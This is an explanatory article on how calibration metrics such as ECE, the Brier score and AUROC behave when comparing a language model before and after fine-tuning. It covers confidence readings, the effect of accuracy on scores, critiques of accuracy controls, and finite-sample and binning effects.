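# Measuring whether fine-tuning changed a language model's calibration

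## What calibration scores measure and how a model's confidence is read

A language model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be correct. Researchers have studied calibration for about seventy-five years, and Lane (2025) counts 82 major metrics for it in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Chatbots go through several rounds of fine-tuning, and researchers want to know whether those rounds make the model's confidence more or less trustworthy. They usually compare calibration scores from before and after.

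Suppose a team fine-tunes a model, finds that its expected calibration error (ECE, the average gap between confidence and accuracy) on a set of trivia questions has risen from 0.05 to 0.15, and reports that fine-tuning made calibration worse. A higher ECE does not guarantee any of the conditions that this conclusion requires. Answers given at the same confidence have to be correct at a different rate than before. For example, answers at 80% confidence might have been right about 80% of the time before fine-tuning and 65% of the time after. The team also has to have measured confidence in the same way, asked the same questions, and graded the answers by the same rule both times.

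### The calibration curve and its scores

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration by a condition that amounts to this:

P(answer is correct, given confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

If a model is perfectly calibrated, 80 of 100 predictions made at a confidence of 0.8 should be right. Calibration is a property of a set of answers. Ten answers at 0.7 are perfectly calibrated if seven are right, but a single answer at 0.7 is off by 0.3 if it is right and by 0.7 if it is wrong. As Lane points out, a single answer can be perfectly calibrated only if its confidence is exactly 0 or 1.

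The calibration curve shows accuracy as a function of confidence. For a perfectly calibrated model, it is the diagonal. Researchers can't observe the curve directly because few answers share exactly the same confidence, so they group answers with similar confidence into bins and plot each bin's accuracy. This plot is called a reliability diagram. Guo and colleagues note that the standard version does not show how many answers fall in each bin.

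ECE boils the diagram down to one number and brings the bin sizes back in:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |acc_b − conf_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, n the total, acc_b the share of the bin's answers that are correct and conf_b their mean confidence. An invented set of 100 answers in five bins works out like this:

| Confidence bin | Answers | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
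|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0–0.2 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.005 |
| 0.2–0.4 | 10 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 15 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.018 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 20 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 50 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.070 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.113. The model is right 62 times out of 100 with a mean confidence of 0.723, a difference of 0.103. ECE is slightly larger because it uses the absolute gap in each bin, so the underconfidence in the bottom bin doesn't cancel any of the overconfidence in other bins.

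If every confidence and accuracy in the table stays the same but the answers are redistributed so that 50 are in the 0.2–0.4 bin and 10 are in the top bin, the calibration curve does not change. ECE still falls to 0.057, about half its earlier value, because fewer answers are in the bins where the model is overconfident. (Overall accuracy also falls, to 42%, and ECE's dependence on accuracy is a separate complication.) A change in the confidence mix, the distribution of confidence values over a test set, can therefore lower ECE even when the calibration curve stays the same.

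Researchers also calculate ECE in different ways. Guo and colleagues divide the confidence range into bins of equal width, while *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) always uses ten bins with equal numbers of answers in each. The choice of bins and the sample size both bias the estimate.

The Brier score is the mean of (confidence − correctness)², where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and it needs no bins. *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) gives the example of a model that is asked for the remainder of 23 divided by 4 and correctly answers "3" with "medium" confidence, which counts as 0.5. That answer scores (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25. Lower is better, but a perfectly calibrated model can still score above zero because the Brier score also rewards sharpness, meaning confidence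 values near 0 or 1. The score can be split into separate terms for calibration and sharpness, which makes it useful for comparing a model before and after fine-tuning.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 at chance and 1 when every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one. Only the order of the confidence values matters, so halving all of them doesn't change AUROC but can make ECE much worse.

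Two tiny models show how far the scores can come apart. Both answer the same ten questions and get the same nine right.

| | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A: 0.9 on every answer | 0 | 0.09 | 0.5 |
| Model B: 0.8 on the nine right answers, 0.2 on the wrong one | 0.20 | 0.04 | 1 |

Model A has a perfect ECE, but its confidence doesn't help you find the wrong answer. Model B is underconfident when right and overconfident when wrong, yet you can always find its mistake from its confidence. A team whose fine-tuning turned B into A could truthfully report better calibration, even though the confidence values no longer helped separate right answers from wrong ones. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point with a system that guesses at random on two-way questions and always outputs 50%, which gives it a perfect ECE.

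### Where the confidence number comes from

Calibration scores require a confidence value for each answer, but a language model does not come with one. As *Express Your Doubts* (2025) explains, the model has a probability distribution over strings of text, built up one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Researchers can use several methods to turn that distribution into a number for how likely an answer is to be correct.

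Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, give the example of a model that is asked "What is the capital of France?" and answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The table uses their example to show the main ways of reading a model's confidence. The other inputs in the table are made up for illustration.

| Reading | Value in the example | Probability of what |
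|---|---|---|
| Single token, with lettered options | 0.60, or 0.80 after rescaling | The next token being the letter for Paris |
| Whole sequence | 0.5 for "Paris", 0.4 for "It's Paris" | The model producing exactly that string |
| Length-normalized sequence | 0.5 for "Paris", 0.74 for "It's Paris" | No event; an average over tokens |
| Stated confidence | 0.95 | The answer being correct |
| Sampling agreement | 0.9 | A new sample giving the same answer |
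| P(True) | 0.85 | The proposed answer being true |

Only stated confidence and P(True) are claims about correctness. The other scores describe what text the model tends to produce, and it takes experiments to find out whether they track correctness. ECE treats any score as a probability of correctness, but *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) notes that a token score need not be one.

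The single-token reading works when the prompt lists the options with letters and the model replies with one of them. Kadavath and colleagues found their largest models well calibrated in this format, and they think it crucial that the model sees the options first. Otherwise some of the probability goes to paraphrases such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". Confidence can be read either as the letter's raw probability or as its share of the probability given to all the option letters. If the letter for Paris gets 0.60, the other letters together get 0.15, and the remaining 0.25 goes to tokens that are not letters, such as the opening word of a sentence, the raw confidence is 0.60 and the rescaled confidence is 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.80. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) defines both versions and warns that neither measures the probability of the final answer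 when a model writes out its reasoning before answering.

For free text, the probability of a sequence is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it. "Paris" and "It's Paris" make the same claim, so the model in the example puts 0.9 on that claim, but neither string alone has that probability. Lin and colleagues describe this as uncertainty over ways of expressing a claim, as opposed to uncertainty about the claim. Longer sentences also tend to have lower probabilities, however confident the model is in their content. Six tokens at 0.9 each, for example, multiply to 0.53.

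The common fix is to take the geometric mean of the token probabilities. If "It's Paris" has three tokens and a probability of 0.4, its score becomes the cube root of 0.4, about 0.74. That is higher than the 0.5 for "Paris", even though the model is less likely to produce the longer answer. Kuhn and colleagues say the practice has little theoretical justification, and *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) calls it ad hoc. A high token score also doesn't rule out a wrong answer. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) points out that, on mathematical questions, the answer tokens can be very likely when they follow mistaken reasoning.

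Stated confidence is what the model writes when a prompt asks for its confidence, either along with the question or after it has answered. The prompt in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) shows the model the question and its own full response and asks for a number from 0 to 100. This is the reading that a chatbot user can see, and it works on models whose token probabilities are hidden. Its weakness is that the values tend to bunch together. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when asked plainly for a percentage. ECE is then little more than the difference between the model's most common confidence value and its accuracy.

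Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled many worked solutions to each problem and took the most common final answer to improve accuracy. On school mathematics problems, the share of samples agreeing with that answer was highly correlated with accuracy, and they suggested using it as an uncertainty estimate. Measuring agreement in free text requires deciding which answers count as the same. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, use a second language model to reduce each sample to a short answer, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. They sample at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, while Wang and colleagues used 0.5 to 0.7, which favours likely tokens. Agreement scores taken at different temperatures therefore measure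 different quantities. At any temperature, a model that repeats the same misconception in every sample gets a confidence of 1.

To measure P(True), the researcher shows the model a question and a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false, and takes the token probability of "(A)" as the model's confidence that the answer is correct. Kadavath and colleagues found that these probabilities were poorly calibrated and typically close to 50% without worked examples in the prompt, but much better calibrated with them.

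The way a model's confidence is read can change its ECE by more than a factor of two without any retraining. Tian and colleagues measured GPT-3.5 on trivia questions and got an ECE of 0.140 from agreement among ten samples, 0.164 from P(True) estimated by sampling, 0.068 from confidence stated along with the answer, and 0.131 from confidence stated in a second round. On science exam questions, the ECE of stated confidence fell from 0.234 to 0.065 when the model listed four guesses with probabilities instead of one. Each method picks its own answer, so accuracy may also differ a little between methods.

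### What the training stages do to an answer

A base model has learned only to predict the next token of existing text. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), it may continue "What is the capital of France?" with "What is the capital of Germany?" If a model is 70% confident on some group of questions but right on 60%, shifting some probability away from the answers it rates most likely would lower its training loss. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that pretraining should already have made such easy improvements, at least where the model can predict how likely it is to give each answer, which is a reason to expect decent calibration in base models.

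Supervised instruction tuning continues training the model on pairs of instructions and good responses. The loss is still for next-token prediction, normally computed only on the response. The model now answers the same question with "The capital of France is Paris."

Preference training uses comparisons between whole responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns to predict which of two responses people prefer, and the language model then learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model. Tian and colleagues give the standard reason this might harm calibration, which is that the objective favours concentrating probability on the preferred answer over matching how often each answer is right. In a quick experiment,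 Kadavath and colleagues found that an RLHF model was badly miscalibrated on multiple-choice questions. Raising the temperature to 2.5, which flattens the probabilities, largely fixed this on three evaluations, so much of that model's miscalibration came from probabilities that were too extreme.

Task fine-tuning is narrower: it trains a model for one job on labelled examples. The label can be a confidence value. Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 on about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems. Each example included the model's own answer, and the target was the model's measured accuracy on problems of that type. They used the model's original answers throughout, so a change in accuracy could not affect the comparison. Ordinary task fine-tuning lacks this safeguard because its purpose is to improve the answers.

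Tuned models are also designed to take input in a fixed format called the chat template. It marks which text comes from the system (standing instructions), the user and the assistant, and ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. A base model normally gets plain text. The template can add text the researcher didn't write. For example, Kim and Kang report that the template of the Qwen2.5 models adds a default system prompt. The template can also change whether the answer begins with a space, and therefore which token comes first.

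Fine-tuning may change several things at once. Accuracy may rise or fall, and the model's confidence values may cluster near the top or spread out. Its answers may differ in wording and length, which changes every sequence probability even where the claim is still "Paris". The model may also state a confidence number more or less often. Kim and Kang drop the answers for which they find no number. In their worst case they kept 89.8% of the questions, because the model's long answers often hit the length limit before the line with the probability. If fine-tuning changes how often that happens, the scores from before and after no longer cover the same questions.

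## Same confidence, different accuracy

Suppose a model gives 90% confidence to every answer, and fine-tuning raises its accuracy from 60% to 80% without changing that confidence. ECE falls from 0.30 to 0.10 and the Brier score falls from 0.33 to 0.17, but only because more of the answers are right.

When a model has constant confidence q and accuracy a, all its answers fall into one bin, and the two scores are:

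ECE = |a − q|

Brier score = a(1 − q)² + (1 − a)q² = q² + a(1 − 2q)

For any confidence q above 0.5, the Brier score falls steadily as accuracy rises, but ECE falls only until accuracy reaches q and then rises. If the model in the example kept its confidence at 90%, its ECE would be zero at 90% accuracy and 0.08 at 98%. Higher accuracy therefore lowers ECE when a model is overconfident and raises it when the model is underconfident. Language models that state their confidence are mostly overconfident, so higher accuracy usually lowers their ECE.

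At q = 1 both formulas reduce to 1 − a, so the calibration score of a model that is always certain equals its error rate, and ranking two such models by ECE is the same as ranking them by accuracy. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that uniformly high confidence can give a deceptively low ECE when accuracy is high. For example, a model that is always certain and right 97% of the time has an ECE of 0.03.

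*When Calibration Rankings Reverse* considers, in an appendix, two models that differ only in how often they are right. They share one distribution of confidence on right answers, with mean μ₁, and another on wrong answers, with mean μ₀. If both models are overconfident in every bin, their ECEs differ by the difference in accuracy multiplied by (1 − μ₁ + μ₀). With a mean confidence of 0.90 on right answers and 0.80 on wrong ones, the multiplier is 0.9, so ten extra points of accuracy lower the ECE by 0.09. With means of 0.95 and 0.35, the multiplier is 0.4. Accuracy therefore affects ECE most when a model's mean confidence is nearly the same on right and wrong answers.

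### Reading mean confidence off published scores

ECE can't be smaller than the absolute difference between mean confidence and accuracy. The weighted gaps between confidence and accuracy in each bin add up to mean confidence minus accuracy, and taking the absolute value of each gap, as ECE does, can't bring the total closer to zero. In *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification*, Wenger, Kjellström and Triebel (2019) prove an equivalent bound in terms of a classifier's mean confidence on its wrong answers and the mean of one minus its confidence on its right ones.

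The two quantities are equal when every bin errs in the same direction. This is useful when a paper reports accuracy and ECE but not mean confidence. Mean confidence is at most accuracy plus ECE, and it equals that sum if the model is overconfident in every bin.

*Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) reports results for a real model before and after fine-tuning. DeepCoder-14B is R1-Distill-Qwen-14B after further reinforcement learning on coding problems. Both are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and both stated their confidence in response to the same prompt. The last column of the table is the sum of accuracy and ECE.

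| Benchmark | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy + ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 0.467 → 0.577 | 0.342 → 0.222 | 0.809 → 0.799 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 0.540 → 0.561 | 0.244 → 0.225 | 0.784 → 0.786 |
| SuperGPQA (mixed difficulty) | 0.407 → 0.414 | 0.386 → 0.378 | 0.793 → 0.792 |
| LiveBench (reasoning puzzles) | 0.587 → 0.627 | 0.265 → 0.222 | 0.852 → 0.849 |

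ECE fell on all four benchmarks, by almost exactly as much as accuracy rose. If both models were overconfident throughout, their mean confidence moved by one point at most. Zeng and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning for reasoning improves calibration beyond what earlier training achieved. For this pair, ECE would be expected to fall this much if the model solved more problems and still stated about 80% confidence. However, AUROC rose by 0.03 to 0.04 on three of the four benchmarks, so the ordering of the confidence values may have improved slightly.

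The accuracy effect can't explain the results for their other pair. Skywork-32B is R1-Distill-Qwen-32B after reinforcement learning on mathematics, and its accuracy on AIME dropped from 0.657 to 0.513. If the model was overconfident and its confidence hadn't changed, ECE should have risen by about 0.14, but it fell from 0.240 to 0.183. Mean confidence was at most 0.696 after training, compared with 0.897 before if the earlier model was overconfident throughout. AUROC rose from 0.813 to 0.928. These figures are imprecise because the test has only 60 questions, which each model answered five times. On GPQA-Diamond, ECE also fell, by 0.043, while accuracy rose by only 0.010.

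ECE also depends on accuracy when one model answers easier and harder questions. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) reports a strong negative correlation between accuracy and ECE in reasoning models, which stayed overconfident on the datasets where they did badly. Claude had the weakest correlation, at −0.69.

### Three attempts to control for accuracy

*When Calibration Rankings Reverse* is the most thorough attempt so far to remove the effect of accuracy from the comparison. It compares eight pairs of model configurations. Three pairs differ in size: Qwen2.5 with 7 and 72 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion, and GPT-OSS with 20 and 120 billion. The other five contrast thinking with non-thinking mode in three Qwen3 models, or high with low reasoning effort in the two GPT-OSS models. Each pair answered questions from five datasets. TriviaQA and FreshQA test factual knowledge,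 while GPQA Diamond, LiveBench and MMLU-Pro test reasoning. The paper measures confidence in three ways: stated confidence, P(True) and agreement among ten samples. This gives 40 combinations of pair and dataset, and 120 cases across the three measures.

None of the pairs consists of the same model before and after fine-tuning. The arithmetic of the accuracy effect still applies to fine-tuning, but the study can't show how often a published before-and-after ranking would change.

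Across the 40 combinations, the gap in accuracy and the gap in raw ECE had a correlation of −0.670, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.81 to −0.45. The further a model's accuracy was above the other's, the further its ECE tended to be below. Three controls measure how much of this difference in ECE remains at equal accuracy.

The **shared outcomes** method computes ECE and the Brier score on only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong, so the two models have the same accuracy on those questions. Across the 40 combinations, this kept between 55% and 93% of the questions, with a median of 78%.

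**Reweighting** keeps every question but weights the more accurate model's answers so that its weighted accuracy equals the other model's. Lowering accuracy from a_A to a_B means giving each right answer the weight a_B / a_A and each wrong answer the weight (1 − a_B) / (1 − a_A). Each answer's confidence stays the same. The paper recommends this control as the default.

An evaluator can pool both models' answers to each question and have each model rate its confidence that each pooled answer is correct. Both models then rate the same answers, so the share of correct answers is the same for both.

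The Qwen2.5 models on TriviaQA, with stated confidence, show how much the choice of control matters:

| | Accuracy | Raw ECE | ECE, shared outcomes | ECE, reweighted | ECE, common pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.414 | 0.328 | 0.270 | 0.328 | 0.284 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.717 | 0.206 | 0.276 | 0.400 | 0.186 |

The larger model does clearly better than the smaller one on raw ECE and with the common pool, but clearly worse after reweighting. The two are almost level on shared outcomes.

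The authors call it a ranking reversal when the model with the better raw score has the worse score under a control. Among the size comparisons, the reversal rate for a given confidence reading, score and control ranged from 0% to 53%. Among the comparisons of thinking modes it reached 65%, for sampling agreement with the common pool. In 28.3% of the 120 cases, no control reversed the ECE ranking. Reversals were much rarer when the models' accuracies were within ten points of each other. Converting the published rates for ECE into counts gives this picture:

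| Confidence reading (40 cases each) | Reversed by shared outcomes | Reversed by reweighting | Reversed by common pool | Reversed by none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 23 | 21 | 11 | 11 |
| P(True) | 10 | 19 | 13 | 12 |
| Sampling agreement | 13 | 11 | 19 | 11 |

Some of these reversals are noise, because many raw or controlled gaps are close to zero. A stricter count, based on resampling the questions 2,000 times, includes only the cases in which the raw and controlled gaps were both clearly different from zero and had opposite signs. At least one control reversed the ECE ranking in 86 of the 120 cases by the simple count and in 31 by the strict one. For the Brier score, the counts were 84 and 45. If the controls are sound, even the strict counts would mean that raw scores often mislead.

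### Reweighting a calibrated model

One way to test a control is to apply it to models whose calibration is known. Suppose model A assigns 80% confidence to every answer and is right 80% of the time, while model B assigns 60% to every answer and is right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, so a fair comparison should find no difference in calibration between them.

Reweighting brings A down to 60% accuracy. Each right answer gets a weight of 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75, and each wrong answer gets a weight of 0.40 / 0.20 = 2. Out of 100 answers, the 80 right ones count as 60 and the 20 wrong ones as 40. A's confidence is still 80%, so its ECE is 0.20. B's ECE is still zero, so the control ranks B above A.

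The result also depends on which model's answers are weighted. If B's answers are weighted up to 80% accuracy instead, B has the ECE of 0.20 and A appears better calibrated. The study always weights the more accurate model's answers down to a lower accuracy, so when the larger or longer-thinking model is more accurate, it gets the false error.

The weights change the base rate (the overall share of right answers), which changes the accuracy that corresponds to a given confidence. We can correct for this with Bayes' rule. A confidence of 80% is odds of 4 to 1. The weights multiply those odds by 0.75 / 2 = 0.375, which gives 1.5 to 1, or 60%. With A's confidence corrected to 60%, its ECE is zero again and the two models tie.

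| | ECE of A | ECE of B | Brier score of A | Brier score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| A reweighted to 60% | 0.20 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| B reweighted to 80% | 0 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| A reweighted to 60%, confidence adjusted | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

By the study's definition, the Brier scores in the second row are a ranking reversal, and neither model has anything wrong with its calibration.

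Statisticians have long made this correction in other fields. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, study medical classifiers that are moved to a population where the disease is rarer or more common. They weight patients by outcome with the same formula and also adjust each score for the new base rate. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) gives the example of a classifier that is calibrated when its two classes are equally common but not when one makes up 80% of cases.

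The adjustment doesn't hide real overconfidence. If a model always says 90% and is right 70% of the time, reweighting it to 50% accuracy turns its confidence into 79%, which is still far too high. (The gap grows from 20 points to 29, so adjusted and raw scores are not on the same scale.)

Reweighting distorts a comparison more when confidence does a poor job of separating right answers from wrong ones. With the weights used for A, a calibrated confidence of 99% should become 97.4%, so leaving it unchanged adds little error. The error is larger for confidences in the middle of the range and for models that give nearly the same confidence to every answer. Stated confidence often clusters this way.

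In the TriviaQA comparison, a calibrated model that assigned 71.7% confidence to every answer and was right 71.7% of the time would have an ECE of 0.303 after reweighting to 41.4% accuracy. The 72-billion-parameter model's reweighted ECE was 0.400, only 0.072 higher than the smaller model's. The larger model was overconfident before reweighting, so its 0.400 combines real overconfidence with error introduced by the weights, and nobody can separate the two using the published averages.

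### The case for reweighting

*When Calibration Rankings Reverse* defends the weights in an appendix by analogy with causal inference. Researchers comparing a treated group with an untreated one often weight people so that the groups match on a confounder, which is something that influences both who gets the treatment and the outcome. In the analogy, the treatment is which model answers, the confounder is whether the answer is right, and the outcome is the error in the confidence.

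The analogy fails because correctness is not a confounder. Age can influence whether a patient gets a drug, but whether an answer is right does not influence which model gave it, because the model produced the answer. Calibration also compares confidence with correctness, so imposing a fixed rate of correct answers changes the quantity under study.

The defence also needs an assumption called conditional exchangeability, which says that the distribution of confidence among right answers, and separately among wrong ones, should be comparable before and after the shift in accuracy. This assumption concerns confidence given correctness, whereas calibration concerns correctness given confidence, so calibration can change with accuracy even when the assumption holds. Suppose two models both give 90% confidence to 80% of their right answers and to 40% of their wrong ones. If the first model is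 right half the time overall, its answers at 90% confidence are right 67% of the time. If the second is right 80% of the time overall, its answers at 90% confidence are right 89% of the time. The two models fully satisfy the assumption, but only the second is close to calibrated at 90%.

The reweighted score therefore describes a hypothetical model whose accuracy has dropped to 60% without any adjustment to its confidence. That might be a useful stress test, but a well-calibrated model would be less confident on harder questions, and the control doesn't account for this. Neither the appendix on reweighting nor the one on the accuracy effect adjusts the confidence values for the new base rate.

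### Selecting questions by shared outcome

Keeping only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong has a related flaw, because it also selects questions by whether the answers were right. Suppose again that we have models A and B, and that A is right on every question that B gets right. Out of 100 questions, both are right on 60 and both are wrong on 20, so each model has an accuracy of 75% on those 80 questions. A's confidence is 80%, which gives it an ECE of 0.05, and B's is 60%, which gives it an ECE of 0.15. Both models are perfectly calibrated on the full set, but here both look miscalibrated and A looks better than B, the reverse of the ranking under the other control.

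The distortion also appears in the TriviaQA results. The two Qwen2.5 models were both right or both wrong on 66.9% of the questions. Together with their accuracies, this implies that both were right on about 40% of all questions and both wrong on about 27%, so each model's accuracy on the selected questions is about 60%. The smaller model's accuracy rises from 41% and its ECE improves, while the larger model's accuracy falls from 72% and its ECE gets worse. When both models are overconfident, this kind of shift favours the less accurate one, just as reweighting does. The paper treats agreement between the two controls, found in 79.2% of cases, as a sign of a stable conclusion, but two methods that err in the same direction would also agree often.

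They also suggest comparing the models' confidence on the questions both got wrong, where higher confidence from the stronger model would indicate more severe overconfidence. A would fail that check because its confidence on those 20 questions is 80%, while B's is 60%. But those are the confidence levels each model should have if it can't distinguish its wrong answers from its right ones.

Forecasters know this problem well. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) simulated 10,000 outcomes and compared an ideal forecast with one that was always 2.5 units too high. The mean absolute errors were 0.64 for the ideal forecast and 2.51 for the biased one. When they kept only the cases with the most extreme outcomes, roughly the top 5%, the errors were 1.35 for the ideal forecast and 1.16 for the biased one. They also cite a proof that if a scoring rule gives its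 best expected score to honest probabilities, it no longer does so when multiplied by a weight that depends on the outcome. With A's weights, a model that is right 80% of the time gets its best expected score by reporting 60% confidence.

Lerch and colleagues advise against grouping cases by outcome but find no such problem with grouping them by forecast. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) also recommends grouping by forecast, as a reliability diagram does. For a language model, this means comparing accuracy at the same confidence while holding the mix of confidence levels fixed.

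The common pool passes this test more easily. It includes both models' answers, right or wrong, and each model rates them afresh, so a calibrated rater can get an ECE near zero. For stated confidence, it reversed about half as many ECE rankings as either of the other controls. But it measures how well a model judges a list of answers, and a model that does this well may still be overconfident in the answers it produces. The model may also favour its own answers over the other model's. The authors treat this control as a diagnostic rather than a replacement for scores on a model's own answers.

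The accuracy effect is beyond dispute, but the reversal rates, which count how often a control changed the ranking, overstate what is known about it. For shared outcomes and reweighting, the control itself caused an unknown share of those changes.

### Comparing models that answer equally well

A simpler approach is to choose questions that the models answer about equally well, which leaves little difference in accuracy to control for. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) includes two sets of factual questions for this reason, since long reasoning does little to help a model recall a fact. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct was right 71.8% of the time with an ECE of 0.129. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model from the same family, was right 72.7% of the time with an ECE of 0.042. The difference in accuracy accounts for about 0.01 of ECE, so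 nearly all of the improvement must have come from different confidence values. The instruction-tuned model put more than 80% of its answers in the two confidence bins centred on 85% and 95%, while the reasoning model used more of the range.

On a second set of factual questions, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was less accurate than its non-reasoning counterpart, GLM-4 (57% against 64%), but had a lower ECE (0.209 against 0.246) and a higher AUROC (0.721 against 0.643). Lower accuracy pushes an overconfident model's ECE up, so accuracy can't explain GLM-Z1's lower ECE. Raw comparisons on mathematics problems, where accuracy often differs by tens of points, are weaker evidence than these results that reasoning models state their confidence differently.

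### What a lower ECE is worth to a user

A good reason to leave accuracy in the score is that someone who sees "90%" next to an answer wants to know how far to trust that number. In the example at the start of this section, the share of 90%-confidence answers that were right rose from 60% to 80%, so a user who trusts those answers is now wrong half as often. The calibration curve has moved towards the diagonal, which means the model is better calibrated by the ordinary definition, and it doesn't matter to the user whether the confidence or the answers changed.

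For that user, raw ECE is the right score, and a score that removed the effect of accuracy would hide a real benefit. But the improvement should not be credited to the model's judgment of its own answers. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) criticises ECE and the Brier score for combining how much a model knows with how well its confidence tracks that knowledge. A researcher who wants to know whether fine-tuning changed the way a model assigns confidence needs to measure the two separately.

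If ECE fell only because accuracy rose, users lose the benefit on harder questions, where the model is less accurate. Zeng and colleagues found that R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had an ECE of 0.240 on competition mathematics, where it answered 66% of questions correctly, and 0.702 on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, where it answered 7% correctly.

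## How bins, sample size and the choice of rated answers change the score

A perfectly calibrated model almost never gets an ECE of zero on a real test. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with 50% confidence, and each answer has an even chance of being right. The model might get 54 or 46 right. Either way, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.04. ECE ignores the direction of the gap, so opposite gaps in different bins don't cancel out.

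### The finite-sample floor

In a bin of n answers, each with probability p of being right, the observed accuracy varies around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). If the variation follows a bell curve, the average deviation, ignoring its sign, is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times the standard deviation. This gives:

expected gap ≈ √(2p(1 − p) / (πn))

ECE averages these gaps over the bins, so a perfectly calibrated model has an expected ECE of about this size. We call this value the finite-sample floor. The table shows the floor when every bin has the same accuracy and the same number of answers.

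| Accuracy | 250 questions, ten bins | 1,000 questions, ten bins | 1,000 questions, one bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.080 | 0.040 | 0.013 |
| 70% | 0.073 | 0.037 | 0.012 |
| 90% | 0.048 | 0.024 | 0.008 |

Every model in the table is perfectly calibrated, yet ECE would fall from 0.040 to 0.024 if fine-tuning raised accuracy from 50% to 90% on 1,000 questions. ECE would fall further, from 0.040 to 0.013, if accuracy stayed at 50% but the confidence values went from being spread over ten bins to all falling into one. Halving the ECE of a perfectly calibrated model requires four times as many questions or a quarter as many bins.

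Researchers cannot correct the score by subtracting the floor, because chance adds less to the measured gap when the real gap is larger. When a bin's real gap is much larger than the chance variation, chance makes the measured gap too large about as often as too small, and the errors average out. With 100 answers per bin and accuracy near 50%, a real gap of 0.10 has an expected measured value of 0.101, while a real gap of 0.02 has an expected measured value of 0.043. If fine-tuning increased the real gap in every bin from 0.02 to 0.10, the measured ECE would be expected to rise by only 0.058 instead of 0.08. Measured ECE therefore tends to understate the harm when fine-tuning makes calibration worse.

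A simulation can find the floor for a particular model and test, which is the average ECE of a perfectly calibrated model with the same confidence values. The researcher keeps those values, randomly marks each answer right with a probability equal to its confidence and wrong otherwise, and computes ECE. Averaging over many repeats gives the floor. An actual ECE close to the floor is not evidence of miscalibration.

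Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, studied this bias in image classifiers. They derive it exactly for a version of ECE that squares the gaps. In a bin of n answers, chance adds this much to the squared gap:

(1/n) × [variance of correctness + variance of confidence − 2 × covariance of the two]

The first term, p(1 − p), shrinks as accuracy rises above 50%. The last term is larger when right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones within the same bin. Minderer and colleagues conclude that, for both reasons, more accurate models have less bias.

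They also show that changing the number of bins can make more accurate models look either better or worse calibrated. They took a family of image classifiers that differed in size and pretraining, and rescaled each model's outputs to correct its overall over- or underconfidence. ECE then rose almost linearly with error rate for some numbers of bins and fell almost linearly for others. As a partial remedy, they suggest plotting ECE against error rate, because the choice of bins rarely changes which models no other model beats on both measures.

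### When errors cancel inside a bin

Fewer bins give a lower floor, but they also hide real errors. Suppose a model gives 90% confidence to half its answers and is right on 94% of them, so it is underconfident by four points. It gives 100% confidence to the other half and is right on 96%, so it is overconfident by four points. If the two halves fall in separate bins, the ECE is 0.04. If they share a bin, mean confidence and accuracy are both 95%, so the ECE is zero.

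With a single bin, ECE is the absolute difference between mean confidence and accuracy. Splitting a bin can raise ECE on the same answers but never lower it. Scores computed with ten bins are therefore not comparable to scores computed with twenty, even if the answers are identical.

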